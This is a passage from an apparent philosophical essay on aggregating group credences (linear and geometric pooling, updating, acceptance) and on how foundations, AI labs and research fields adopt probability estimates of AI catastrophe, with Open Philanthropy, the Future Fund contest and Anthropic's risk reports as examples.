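Averaging members' credences avoids the contradictions that majority voting can cause. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman in which 20 of a museum's 100 guards believe that Albert is planning a theft, another 20 suspect Bernard, and another 20 suspect Cecil. Jennifer Lackey objects that a group following the majority would believe that one of the three is planning a theft and also that none of them is. Averaging gives a consistent result. If each suspicious guard is certain about one culprit and the other 40 are certain that there is no plot, the average credence is 0.2 for each suspect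 and 0.6 for a plot. More generally, if every member's credences obey the laws of probability, so do the averages.

When there are more than two possibilities, linear pools are also the only rules that meet two conditions: the group's credence in each claim depends only on the members' credences in that claim, and the group adopts the members' opinions whenever these are identical. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, prove a similar result for groups that consider only a limited set of connected claims. One practical benefit of the first condition is that nobody can change the group's credence in snow by adding a question about hail to the agenda.

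Choosing the weights is harder. Equal weights treat everyone fairly, but a group that mainly wants to be right has reason to give its better judges more weight. A linear pool also can't generally weight officers differently by subject, though it would be natural to trust different officers on different subjects. Suppose a program may succeed, fail harmlessly or do harm. One officer gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the foundation uses the first officer's probability of success and the second's probability of harm, the two add up to 1.1, but the probabilities of all three outcomes must total 1.

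Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Officer 1 claims to be certain of A instead of reporting 0.9, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.533. The median would stay at 0.5, and under plausible assumptions, using the median gives people no reason to misreport. But medians can violate the laws of probability. If three officers each assign 0.6 to a different one of three outcomes and 0.2 to the other two, the median for every outcome is 0.2, so the medians add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

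Officers' credences may be incoherent before anyone pools them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two influenza experts whose credences might guide the allocation of research money. Amira gives a pandemic in the coming year 0.5 and its absence 0.1, while Benito gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Neither pair adds up to 1. One repair adds the same amount to both credences so that they do, which changes Amira's to 0.7 and 0.3. Another multiplies both by the same amount, which changes hers to about 0.83 and 0.17. If the group takes a weighted average, with 0.4 on Amira and 0.6 on Benito, the additive repair gives a pandemic 0.46 whether the group repairs or averages first. The multiplicative repair gives 0.48 if the group repairs first and 0.44 if it averages first. Pettigrew shows that the additive repair fits linear pooling and the multiplicative repair fits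 geometric pooling.

### What averaging does to independence and evidence

The foundation could instead calculate its chance of success by averaging the officers' credences in A and in B, which gives 0.5 for each, and then multiplying the results, since everyone agrees that the claims are independent. That gives 0.25 rather than 0.143. If the foundation funds only programs with at least a 20% chance of success, it would fund this one at 0.25 but not at 0.143. The choice between the two methods resembles the grant board's choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List 2014) develops a premise-based approach for credences, in which a group first pools its credences in basic claims, and the results then constrain its credences in claims derived from them.

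The gap arises because averaging turns a disagreement among the officers into a connection between the claims. Officer 1 is confident of A and doubts B, while Officer 2 doubts A and is confident of B. In the averaged opinion, A and B therefore tend not to be true together, even though every officer thinks they are unrelated. The effect is often smaller. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999) gives an example in which one agent assigns 0.5 to each of two independent events and another assigns them 0.8 and 0.6. The average probability that both events happen is 0.365, while the product of the averages is 0.3575.

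Dietrich and List doubt that a group must always preserve its members' agreement that two claims are independent, since the agreement may be accidental. They think the case for preserving it is stronger when the agreement reflects a view about causes. If the officers think that nothing about the research affects the laboratories' willingness to use it, 0.25 is the better figure for the foundation.

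Another problem with averaging is that the result can depend on whether the foundation pools its officers' opinions before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose everyone learns that A is true. If the foundation has already pooled its officers' full opinions, it divides its credence that A and B are both true by its credence in A, and its credence in B becomes 0.143 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.287. If the officers update first, each keeps the same credence in B, because each thinks A is irrelevant to it. The foundation's credence in B is then the average of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.5.

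The figure is lower because updating an average shifts weight toward the members who thought the evidence likely. Officers 1, 2 and 3 gave A credences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, so learning A changes their weights from a third each to 0.6, 0.067 and 0.333. Officer 1, who doubts B, now counts most. This might be reasonable if predicting A correctly were a sign of good judgment about B, but the officers may have no such reason to defer to Officer 1. The weights don't shift when all members give the evidence the same credence in advance. Gordienko and colleagues give an example in which three people all assign 0.7 to the claim that an aging population is straining health care and pensions. They differ on whether the country needs new immigration policies, but after they learn that the first claim is true, their pooled credence in the second is 0.667 whether they average before or after updating.

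This dependence on timing matters when an organization acts on its credences. An employee who knows that A is true and wants the foundation to be more confident of B can announce the news before the officers pool their opinions rather than after. The foundation can also lose money by trading on its credences. Before learning A, it would sell for 30 cents a bet that pays $1 if B is true and is void if A is false. If it learned A and then polled its officers again, it would pay 49 cents to buy the bet back. It therefore loses 19 cents if A is true and breaks even if A is false.

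### What geometric pooling repairs and costs

Geometric pooling removes both discrepancies here. The product of the officers' credences in both claims being true is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.002025. The product is the same for A alone being true (0.81 × 0.01 × 0.25) and for the other two possibilities, so each of the four has a probability of 0.25 after rescaling.

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
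|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| B after learning A, if the group pools first | 0.287 | 0.5 |
| B after learning A, if the officers update first | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agreement in the last two rows holds in general. When members learn something together, each multiplies their credence in every possibility by a factor that reflects how well that possibility fits the news, then rescales. Because the weights add up to 1, the geometric pool of the updated credences contains that factor exactly once, as it would if the group had pooled first and then updated.

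Pennock and Wellman point out that the geometric pool always preserves the independence of two events when they are the only events considered, but may not when there is a third. If everyone agrees that two events are independent and that a third depends on both, the pooled credences will generally make the first two dependent.

The geometric pool also makes the group's credence in a claim depend on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose two officers each give a project a 0.5 chance of success but disagree about how it might fail. One gives technical failure 0.4 and political failure 0.1, and the other reverses those numbers. If they pool only success and failure, success gets 0.5. If they pool all three outcomes, success still gets 0.5 before rescaling, but each kind of failure gets the square root of 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2. The total is 0.9, so rescaling raises the foundation's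 credence in success to 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.556, which is higher than either officer's because they disagree about how the project might fail.

The usual version of geometric pooling requires every member to give every possibility some credence, because a single zero would rule out a possibility whatever the others thought. A credence close to zero can also lower the result greatly. If one officer thinks a program has 1 chance in 1,000 of preventing a catastrophe and another thinks it has 1 in a billion, the linear pool gives about 1 in 2,000 and the geometric pool about 1 in a million. The foundation would therefore meet Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 only with the linear pool.

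Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling only for members who share the same information. If three officers start at 0.5 and each reaches 0.9 from private evidence, the foundation has more evidence than any one of them, so it should be more confident than 0.9. Linear and geometric pooling both give 0.9. For this case, Dietrich and List propose multiplying the credences without taking a root, which gives 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.001), or about 0.999. That figure would be far too high if the officers had all read the same report.

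No other rule can combine all the advantages. Pennock and Wellman cite a theorem by the statistician Christian Genest that no opinion pool meets all of these conditions:

- the group's credence in a claim is the same whether members pool their full opinions or only their credences in that claim;
- pooling before or after learning the same evidence makes no difference;
- the group adopts the members' opinions when they are identical;
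- no single member's opinions always become the group's.

Linear pools with more than one influential member fail the second condition, and the corresponding geometric pools fail the first. A foundation that wants its credences to behave like a rational person's has to give up a property it would like its pool to have.

### Officers who want the same grant for opposite reasons

A foundation needs goals as well as credences, and pooling its officers' goals and credences can make it reject something they all want. Suppose a foundation with two officers is considering a grant to a new policy institute. Officer 1 favors strict regulation and expects the institute to recommend it. Officer 2 opposes strict regulation and expects the institute to recommend light regulation, so both want to make the grant.

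| | Credence in s | Value of funding if s | Value of funding if not s | Expected value of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Officer 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Averaged group | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each officer values doing nothing at 0.1 and funding the institute at more than 0.1, so both want to make the grant. When the group averages their judgments, it also values doing nothing at 0.1 but values funding at 0, so it turns the institute down.

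Changing the weights can get this grant funded, but it doesn't solve the problem. Let q be the group's credence in s, and let v be the weight it gives to Officer 1's values, with the rest going to Officer 2's. Funding is then worth 2v − 1 to the group if s is true and 1 − 2v if s is false, so its expected value is (2v − 1)(2q − 1). If the value of doing nothing rises from 0.1, both officers still prefer the grant until that value reaches 0.8. But if q lies between their credences of 0.1 and 0.9, the group's expected value for the grant reaches 0.8 only when q = 0.9 and v = 1, or when q = 0.1 and v = 0, and in either case the group has adopted one officer's credence and values. With any other fixed q and v, the group will refuse some grant that both officers want.

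The geometric pool also gives q = 0.5, so it doesn't help. The calculation shows that a group that combines credences separately from values in this way, and gives both officers some influence, can't always follow their unanimous preferences.

It is doubtful, though, that the foundation should follow these officers' unanimous preference, and the averaged group may well be right to refuse the grant. Each officer supports it expecting the other to be disappointed. Whatever the institute recommends, one officer gains 1 and the other loses 1, so their combined payoff is 0 from funding and 0.2 from doing nothing. If Officer 1 came to share Officer 2's credence, the grant's expected value for Officer 1 would drop to −0.8.

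The conflict also depends on the officers having different values. If they judge grants by the foundation's charter instead of their own politics, they can share one set of values and differ only about the facts. Linear pooling then never overrules a unanimous preference, because a grant's expected value under the averaged credences is the average of the officers' expected values, but geometric pooling still can. The two officers discussed earlier both gave their project a 0.5 chance of failure. Each would pay $48,000 for insurance that pays the foundation $100,000 if the project fails, since the expected payout is $50,000. Geometrically pooling their credences in all three outcomes lowers the foundation's credence in failure to 0.444, which makes the insurance worth about $44,400, so the foundation refuses it.

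### One person's credence

An organization can avoid most of these problems by adopting one person's credence as its own. That person can still treat the other members' opinions as evidence and update on them. Statisticians call such a person a "supra Bayesian", and Pennock and Wellman describe taking the resulting credence as the group's. Learning then causes no special difficulty, because there is only one set of credences to update. But the person must first judge how likely every combination of opinions would be if each possibility were true, including how much the officers tend to make the same mistakes.

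In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) need a group's credence to measure its share of blame. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will all die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that 10 others will overfish, so each thinks his own choice makes almost no difference, and all of them overfish. Calculating how much the group could have reduced the risk by coordinating requires probabilities for what would have happened. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is "certainly not clear" what a group's epistemic state should be. They allow using either one fisherman's beliefs or society's view of what a reasonable person would believe.

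The director's credence is the obvious candidate for a foundation's own. If staff act on it, it fits List's description of a corporate attitude, but the foundation then looks less like a separate agent and more like a person with helpers, as it did when one spokesperson settled everything. The foundation's credence might also jump when a new director arrives, without any new evidence. A committee makes such a jump less likely, but its members need a way to combine their credences.

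### An official figure or a range

A foundation can also adopt an official figure. Its officers might pool their opinions to choose the starting number, and the foundation would then revise it by its own rules instead of polling them again whenever news arrives. Suppose it adopts 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for success, and treats A and B as independent. When it learns A, its credence in success becomes 0.5, whatever the officers now think. It no longer has two different figures depending on when the officers are polled, and it can't be led to accept the losing pair of bets.

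As evidence accumulates, officers may come to disagree with the official figure and stop using it. A foundation that wants the figure to guide its decisions will have to poll them again from time to time, and each new poll may change the figure for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

A group can avoid choosing one number by using a range. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that if one person gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.4, the group's opinion might be the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.4. The three officers' range would be 0.09 to 0.25 for success and 0.1 to 0.9 for B. The range for B would stay the same after the foundation learned A, whether the officers updated before or after combining their opinions.

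A range of probabilities becomes a problem when the foundation has to act. If it funds programs with at least a 20% chance of success, a range from 9% to 25% doesn't determine whether to fund this one. The foundation needs a further rule, such as using the lowest figure or the middle one, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of pool. A range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 raises the same problem, because it includes most of the thresholds that defenders of probability discounting have proposed.

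### Acceptance instead of credence

Another response is that organizations accept claims rather than have credences, much as Ben could accept the grant for the board's purposes while believing that the project should not get the money. A board can decide by vote what to accept, whereas people usually can't decide what to believe.

Elkin and Pettigrew describe two theories of group belief that fit this approach. Raimo Tuomela holds that a group's belief depends largely on joint acceptance by its operative members, those who act on its behalf. Margaret Gilbert holds that it depends on the members' joint commitment to believe something as a body, which no member can cancel alone. Neither theory requires the members to believe the claim personally.

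A foundation can accept a claim about a probability, such as that a program has a 25% chance of success. If its staff use that number to compare grants, the foundation will act much as if it had a credence of 0.25. But if it really had that credence, and shared the officers' view that A and B are independent, it should move to 0.5 as soon as it learns A. If it has only accepted 25% for this year's budget, it can keep using that number until the board meets again. Many official estimates are probably accepted in this way, and calling them credences would exaggerate how closely they follow the evidence.

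Some of the grant board's trouble returns when an organization accepts claims outright, without attaching probabilities to them. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) examines one method, pooling credences and accepting every claim that reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the pooled credences in two independent claims are both 0.7. The foundation accepts each claim, but it doesn't accept that both are true, because its credence in that is only 0.49.

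Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, show how hard this is to avoid. They consider rules that turn any set of members' credences into yes-or-no group beliefs. They require the group to believe whatever follows from its beliefs and whatever every member is certain of, and not to believe anything every member is certain is false. They also require the group's view on each claim to depend only on the members' credences in that claim. When the claims are connected closely enough, the only rules left are oligarchies, in which the group believes a claim exactly when everyone in some fixed subset of members is certain of it. If the rule must treat all members alike, that subset is the whole group. None of the three program officers is certain either way about A or B, so under such a rule the foundation would have no view on either claim.

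A foundation can escape this result by letting its view on one claim depend on its views on others, as the grant board did. But it would still lose information it needs to compare grants. If it accepts only that a program will probably fail, it can't distinguish a 1 in 10 chance of success from a 1 in 100,000 chance. The case for funding AI safety in Greaves and MacAskill's example depends on a chance about as small as the second. An organization that reasons about such chances has to accept numerical estimates, even if it has no credences in the full sense.

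An organization can accept an estimate without being justified in holding it. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Lackey's account, on which a group's belief is justified only if a significant share of its operative members have justified beliefs of their own, on grounds that fit together. The belief must also survive if the members disclose all their relevant evidence and discuss it rationally. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest extending the account to credences, and connect the disclosure requirement to the condition that updating before or after pooling should give the same result. A board that votes for a 25% estimate has a corporate attitude as soon as its staff act on it. But if the officers would abandon that estimate after comparing their evidence, the foundation isn't justified in holding it.

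## Foundations, laboratories and research communities compared

Whether a real organization has credences of its own depends on who makes its decisions, what it treats as its official position, and whether it acts on that position when its members disagree. Foundations, AI laboratories and research fields differ in all three. Several have published judgments about how likely an AI catastrophe is, which are easy to confuse with judgments about their own chance of preventing one.

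### How Coefficient Giving approves grants

Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (*Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, 2025). It advises donors on where to give, and most of the money it has directed came from Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

A grant usually begins when a staff member, the investigator, finds a possible recipient and writes a short case for looking further. If senior colleagues agree, the investigator typically spends one to three months on the proposal, then sends a longer case to a manager and the senior leadership. These approvers discuss it with the investigator and often decide within two weeks. The organization then recommends the grant to whichever body will pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which makes its own legal checks before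 formally approving the payment. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, more than 99.5% of the grants that passed the approvers were funded, and in most of the other cases the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. The paying body can legally refuse a grant, but in practice the approvers decide almost every one that reaches them.

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on the organization's AI grants, writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the AI staff themselves disagree a good deal about which grants to recommend, and that the organization has never made these decisions by majority vote. It therefore avoids the grant board's problem of inconsistent majorities. But when a few senior people decide, it is less clear that the resulting view belongs to the organization rather than to them.

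In the early years two people decided. In a post from around 2016, Open Philanthropy explained that every recommended grant needed the approval of Tuna, then its president, and Holden Karnofsky, its executive director. The reason it gave was that a small number of decision-makers can approve sophisticated grants that would be hard to explain to a larger group. In 2017 it added a rule about how far the two had to agree with each program officer:

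- At least 50% of an officer's grantmaking had to be grants that Tuna and Karnofsky understood and supported.
- Up to 40% could be grants that had not persuaded them, if they could easily imagine supporting them after learning more.
- Up to 10% could be grants that met neither test, subject to basic checks for risks to the organization.

Under this rule, up to half of an officer's grantmaking could rest on judgments that neither Tuna nor Karnofsky shared. The arrangement resembles that of the imaginary foundation, which followed its scientists on science and its finance panel on money. Unlike a linear pool, it lets the foundation rely on whoever knows each subject best. The disadvantage is that the foundation's grants need not reflect a single credence. An officer who funds biosecurity and another who funds AI safety could assign quite different probabilities to an AI catastrophe and spend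 accordingly. Some of this freedom remains, since certain senior staff have a small pool for grants outside the standard process.

The founders have more influence over which fields receive any money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna (the chair), Moskovitz, Elie Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger as the four board members of the company that employs its grant investigators. Tuna, Moskovitz and Berger also sit on the four-person board of its research organization.

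Before the name change, Good Ventures decided to leave a few smaller areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said that it had made this decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. Its leaders had too little time to engage with so many strategies and wanted to concentrate on those they felt more "bought in" to, though they recognized they were probably passing up significant opportunities. Good Ventures also declined then to fund research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. By October 2025 it was open to funding this research.

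The staff's judgment was not enough to move the money in these cases. If a corporate attitude is the one an organization acts on, then the attitude that mattered belonged to Good Ventures, and so largely to its two founders. Still, the organization is more than those two people and a staff that assists them. It can recommend a project to other donors when Good Ventures doesn't want to fund it, and Muehlhauser writes that it regularly did so for right-of-center work on AI policy. It also continued to investigate and approve grants after Karnofsky, who had co-founded and led it, left in 2024. It therefore does well on Pettit's test for a group agent, which is whether its procedures keep working when members are replaced.

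One participant in the same discussion worried that dependence on Good Ventures may affect the staff's estimates as well as their choices. Staff have reason to avoid repeated disagreement with their main funder, which gives them a motive to find that the grants it dislikes are also poor value. Ben, on the grant board, voted against a premise he believed to get the outcome he wanted, whereas staff might come to believe the convenient premise. The participant argued from incentives and gave no examples of distorted estimates, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

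An organization can also be slow to act on what it believes. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, Tuna expressed regret that her organization had waited, partly for more data, after identifying lead poisoning as a possible area of work in 2019. One late start doesn't disqualify the organization as an agent on List and Pettit's account.

### Two contests about AI risk

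In September 2022 Nick Beckstead announced a prize competition for the Future Fund, a foundation linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He published probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do any job a human can for $25 an hour or less, or that changes the world as much as such AI would. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of these probabilities to a stated threshold, and $1.5 million for one that moved either of the table's first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%.

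Six months later, in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched what they called its spiritual successor, with $225,000 in prizes. The contest rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023) gave the range of credences among the employees who would judge the essays, but no official probabilities.

| Claim | Future Fund's figure | Thresholds for $500,000 | Open Philanthropy's judges |
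|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it leads to existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | about 5% to 50% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | about 10% to 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | no figure |

The two contests defined AGI slightly differently, but their figures can still be compared. Beckstead described his figures as fair betting odds, at which the fund would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against a claim. He didn't claim that they came from detailed models or statistics.

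The 15% is the probability of catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. Beckstead wrote that his credence in AGI was spread over the century in roughly the shape of a trapezoid, about twice as dense at the start as at the end. Together with his 60% for the whole period, this implies a chance of about 41% that AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying by 15% gives a chance of about 6% that it arrives by then and causes such a catastrophe. Even if the Future Fund could have removed this danger entirely, its chance of making the difference would have been only about 6%. None of the three claims was about how much of the danger its grants could remove.

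In a footnote, Beckstead explained that these figures were his own and "don't necessarily represent the Future Fund team as a whole or its funders". Yet the fund used them much as if they were its own. It promised to pay if they moved, and it expected large changes in them to affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. If an essay had lowered Beckstead's 15% to 6% but hadn't changed his colleagues' credences, it's unclear whether the fund would have owed the prize, because the rules described success as changing "our minds" and left the final decision to the fund's discretion.

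As an outside check, the fund also planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, review some of the entries. If the panel thought someone had deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would pay that person at least $200,000. The panel could therefore cost the fund money without changing its probabilities. Before this arrangement had much chance to work, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned, which left no fund to act on Beckstead's credences. He added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

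Open Philanthropy's judges came from both its global health team and its longtermist team, and it kept their names secret so that entrants would not write for any one person. The Future Fund chose its thresholds as positions that would significantly alter its thinking about AI. The most and least confident of Open Philanthropy's judges gave estimates almost exactly at the two thresholds for AGI by 2043, and their estimates for catastrophe were even further apart. If such differences matter as much as the Future Fund thought, these judges had reason to favor quite different grants, though they all worked for the same organization.

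The range from 5% to 50% is better understood as a description of the judges than as Open Philanthropy's own imprecise credence. Nothing in the rules indicates that Open Philanthropy used the range to choose grants, and a different panel might have produced a different one. Choosing one number from the range would also require a rule. With one judge at each end, a linear pool gives 27.5% and a geometric pool gives about 19%.

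Such a range is also hard to interpret because one person can give two answers to the same question. Muehlhauser distinguishes his "inside view" from the overall view he reaches after considering reference classes and partly deferring to other people. Since 2010, his inside view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose most of their power. His overall view is more agnostic and has not always reached "probably". If some judges had reported their inside views and others their overall views, the range would have mixed the two. If everyone had already deferred to colleagues before answering, an average would have counted some opinions more than once.

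Entrants to the 2023 contest could win by changing a judge's probability estimate, changing the shape of the judge's distribution, or clarifying what further research was needed. In the later rounds, two-thirds of the score depended on whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts. The contest therefore measured changes in several judges' beliefs, and it included no step for the organization itself to adopt a new credence.

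Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. He warned readers not to treat the six winners as a guide to the organization's settled preferences, since the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. He also announced a separate $75,000 award for a forecasting tournament, calling its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", and said this worldview informs the organization's AI grants. A worldview that outsiders can challenge and that guides an organization's spending is close to a corporate attitude, even if nobody has attached a probability to it.

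### Whether a foundation's grants reveal its beliefs

Open Philanthropy nevertheless denied having an official view about AI. When Ajeya Cotra circulated *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), her forecast of when AI would transform the world, she noted that its conclusions did not yet reflect the organization's "institutional view". The "yet" suggests that such a view might follow. But in an October 2024 list of its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy wrote of an institutional view that "No such view exists", and explained that its program staff and grantees often disagreed.

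In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, asks whether OpenPhil had a view in practice. He believed that two staff reports had effectively controlled its funding in the years before ChatGPT: Cotra's, whose median date for AGI he gives as about 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith's, which put the risk at around 5%. He recalls staff telling him that the reports were representative and that OpenPhil would judge requests from his research institute on roughly those assumptions. He is unimpressed that colleagues were free to disagree in discussion, and asks whether anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had real power over large amounts of money.

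A staff report at Open Philanthropy could take more than a year and go through outside expert review without becoming the organization's position. A report could also come to guide every grant without anyone declaring it official.

Several people with knowledge of the organization answered on another forum, LessWrong. According to one reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, most of its money for AI safety went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the two reports suggested. Many staff thought these scenarios were more likely than the reports implied, and many also thought funders could do more about them. According to another reply, most of the people working on these grants estimated the risk as higher than Carlsmith did. These replies are recollections and cite no grant records, but they come from people better placed than Yudkowsky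 to know.

Even if the replies are right about where the money went, they don't show what the organization believed. Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million on one of two programs. The first lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but only if AGI comes soon. The second lowers it by 1 point, but only if AGI comes late. A foundation that thinks early arrival has a 20% chance expects a reduction of 1 point from the first program (0.2 × 5) and 0.8 points from the second (0.8 × 1), so it should fund the first. The same is true at any probability of early arrival above 1 in 6. An outsider who sees only the grant therefore can't tell whether the foundation thinks early arrival is unlikely or nearly certain.

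The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky's inference. A foundation might turn down his institute because it expects AGI to arrive late, or because it expects AGI soon and doubts that the institute's research would help. An observer can infer an organization's beliefs from its grants only by also knowing what it thinks each grant would achieve. Those estimates bear more directly on its chance of success than its AGI forecast does, but published debates about timelines rarely include them.

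Public writings can mislead as well. One person who replied to Yudkowsky remembers a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They wanted to keep this confidential because they feared that others would hear that AI was important, but not that it was dangerous, and would want to be involved. If the memory is accurate, the organization's reports presented a selection of opinions that made it look calmer than some of its advisers were.

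Yudkowsky also complains that the 2023 contest gave all its prizes to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. Several winning titles support him, including *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. He considers this typical of an institution that likes to seem open to criticism. However, a contest that pays people to change its judges' minds will tend to reward arguments against whatever the judges already think. These essays would have challenged a judge who put the risk at 50%, but would have been closer to reassurance for one who put it at 5%. Outsiders cannot tell which description fits better, because the judges were anonymous and their individual credences were not published.

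### Anthropic's risk ratings

AI laboratories have more formal ways of adopting a position on risk, at least when the risk comes from their own products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, produces risk reports under a written procedure, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July 2026. In the first report under version 3, Anthropic assessed how much catastrophic risk of several kinds its systems posed, given their capabilities and the precautions in place.

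Anthropic makes a similar judgment when it releases a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company had assessed an earlier and more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and had found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Alignment risk is, roughly, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as rating the risk from Opus 5 very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

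The ratings are official, whereas Beckstead's 15% was one employee's estimate. But "very low" doesn't specify a probability, and two models can both have a very low risk even though one is riskier than the other. Someone who discounts small probabilities may need the number to decide whether to disregard the risk. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is far above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 and a risk of 1 in a million is below it, but people might call either very low.

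For some decisions, the company's policy also determines who must approve the judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one such rule. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk assessment, which estimates how much its own conduct adds to the existing danger, the risk report must be approved by the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the board. An independent third party must review the report if the model is "highly capable" by the policy's demanding standard and the company has heavily redacted the report. Since April 2026, the Trust can also ask for an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

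An approved report fits List's description of a corporate attitude well. It results from a procedure, the company relies on it when deciding whether to proceed, and members don't change it merely by disagreeing. If an engineer privately thinks that a model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but the approved report describes the risk as very low, the company's position remains that the risk is very low until the engineer persuades the people responsible for the report. A poll showing that most engineers agree with the rating would not give it more authority either.

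The procedure binds Anthropic less firmly than a law would, because the company wrote it and keeps revising it. The first version dates from September 2023, the second from October 2024, and the third had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The ability to revise is not a defect in an agent, and Pettit's account requires it. But outsiders can rely less on a commitment that the company can amend itself, and for them the Trust's powers matter mainly as a restraint on the company's judgment.

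Anthropic revises its goals too. In April 2026 it announced that it had reached two of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. We would expect a group agent to compare its results with its aims and adjust the aims in this way. A company can verify successes like these, but they are much smaller than preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic could reach every such goal and still make little difference to whether a catastrophe happens.

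GovAI points out that a risk report under the policy allows Anthropic to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to go ahead with its own work. These two positions can be consistent. For example, the probability of catastrophe might be 10% if the company stops and 10.2% if it continues. The company can consider 10% intolerable and still think that stopping would barely help, because its competitors would carry on.

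In this example the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. An organization's chance of success has the same form but the opposite sign. A marginal risk assessment is therefore far more informative about an organization's own effect than a general estimate of the danger. But it can also encourage laboratories to reason like the asteroid crews. If each correctly reports that its own work adds only a little to a risk that the others would create anyway, they may all continue, although together they create most of the risk.

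### Research fields and the teams inside them

A research field has members, common questions and often widely shared opinions, but nobody can make decisions on its behalf. AI safety has no board that could adopt a probability of catastrophe for all its researchers, and no rule for dealing with contradictions between their views. If one researcher publishes an estimate of 5% and another publishes 50%, at least one of them may be badly wrong, but the field has not contradicted itself. Although a field lasts for decades, it is no more a group agent than the strangers on the beach were.

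People still talk about fields as if they had a single opinion. Yudkowsky criticized Oxford's effective altruists as well as Open Philanthropy, and treated them as sharing long timelines. One person who replied admitted being wrong about timelines but objected to being treated as representative of the whole group. Because the Oxford researchers had never agreed to follow a spokesperson, one member's mistake could not be attributed to all of them.

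A team inside a field is often different from the field as a whole. A small group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses very quickly, and members discussed it in replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One of them had argued for calling it *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, said the eventual title was not even a first choice, and thought the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. Another said the scenario was a plausible path on roughly the most likely schedule, and was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027.

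So the team could choose a title that not all its members preferred, present it as their joint work, and reconsider it in response to criticism. On this matter at least, the team had a position that it could have decided to change. In the same discussion, someone called the scenario the AI safety community's "most successful public output". That is a natural way to speak, but the community never approved the title or the date and had no means of withdrawing them.

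Gilbert's theory of joint commitment makes it easier to attribute beliefs to a whole field. On that theory, chemists might collectively believe in the periodic table. If a chemist dismissed it in a lecture, colleagues would do more than politely disagree, and might feel entitled to an explanation. A critic can reply that they would object because the evidence is overwhelming, not because they are committed to one another. The dispute hardly matters for AI catastrophe, because researchers are plainly not committed to any shared probability of it. A researcher who moves from 10% to 40% breaks no commitment to colleagues.

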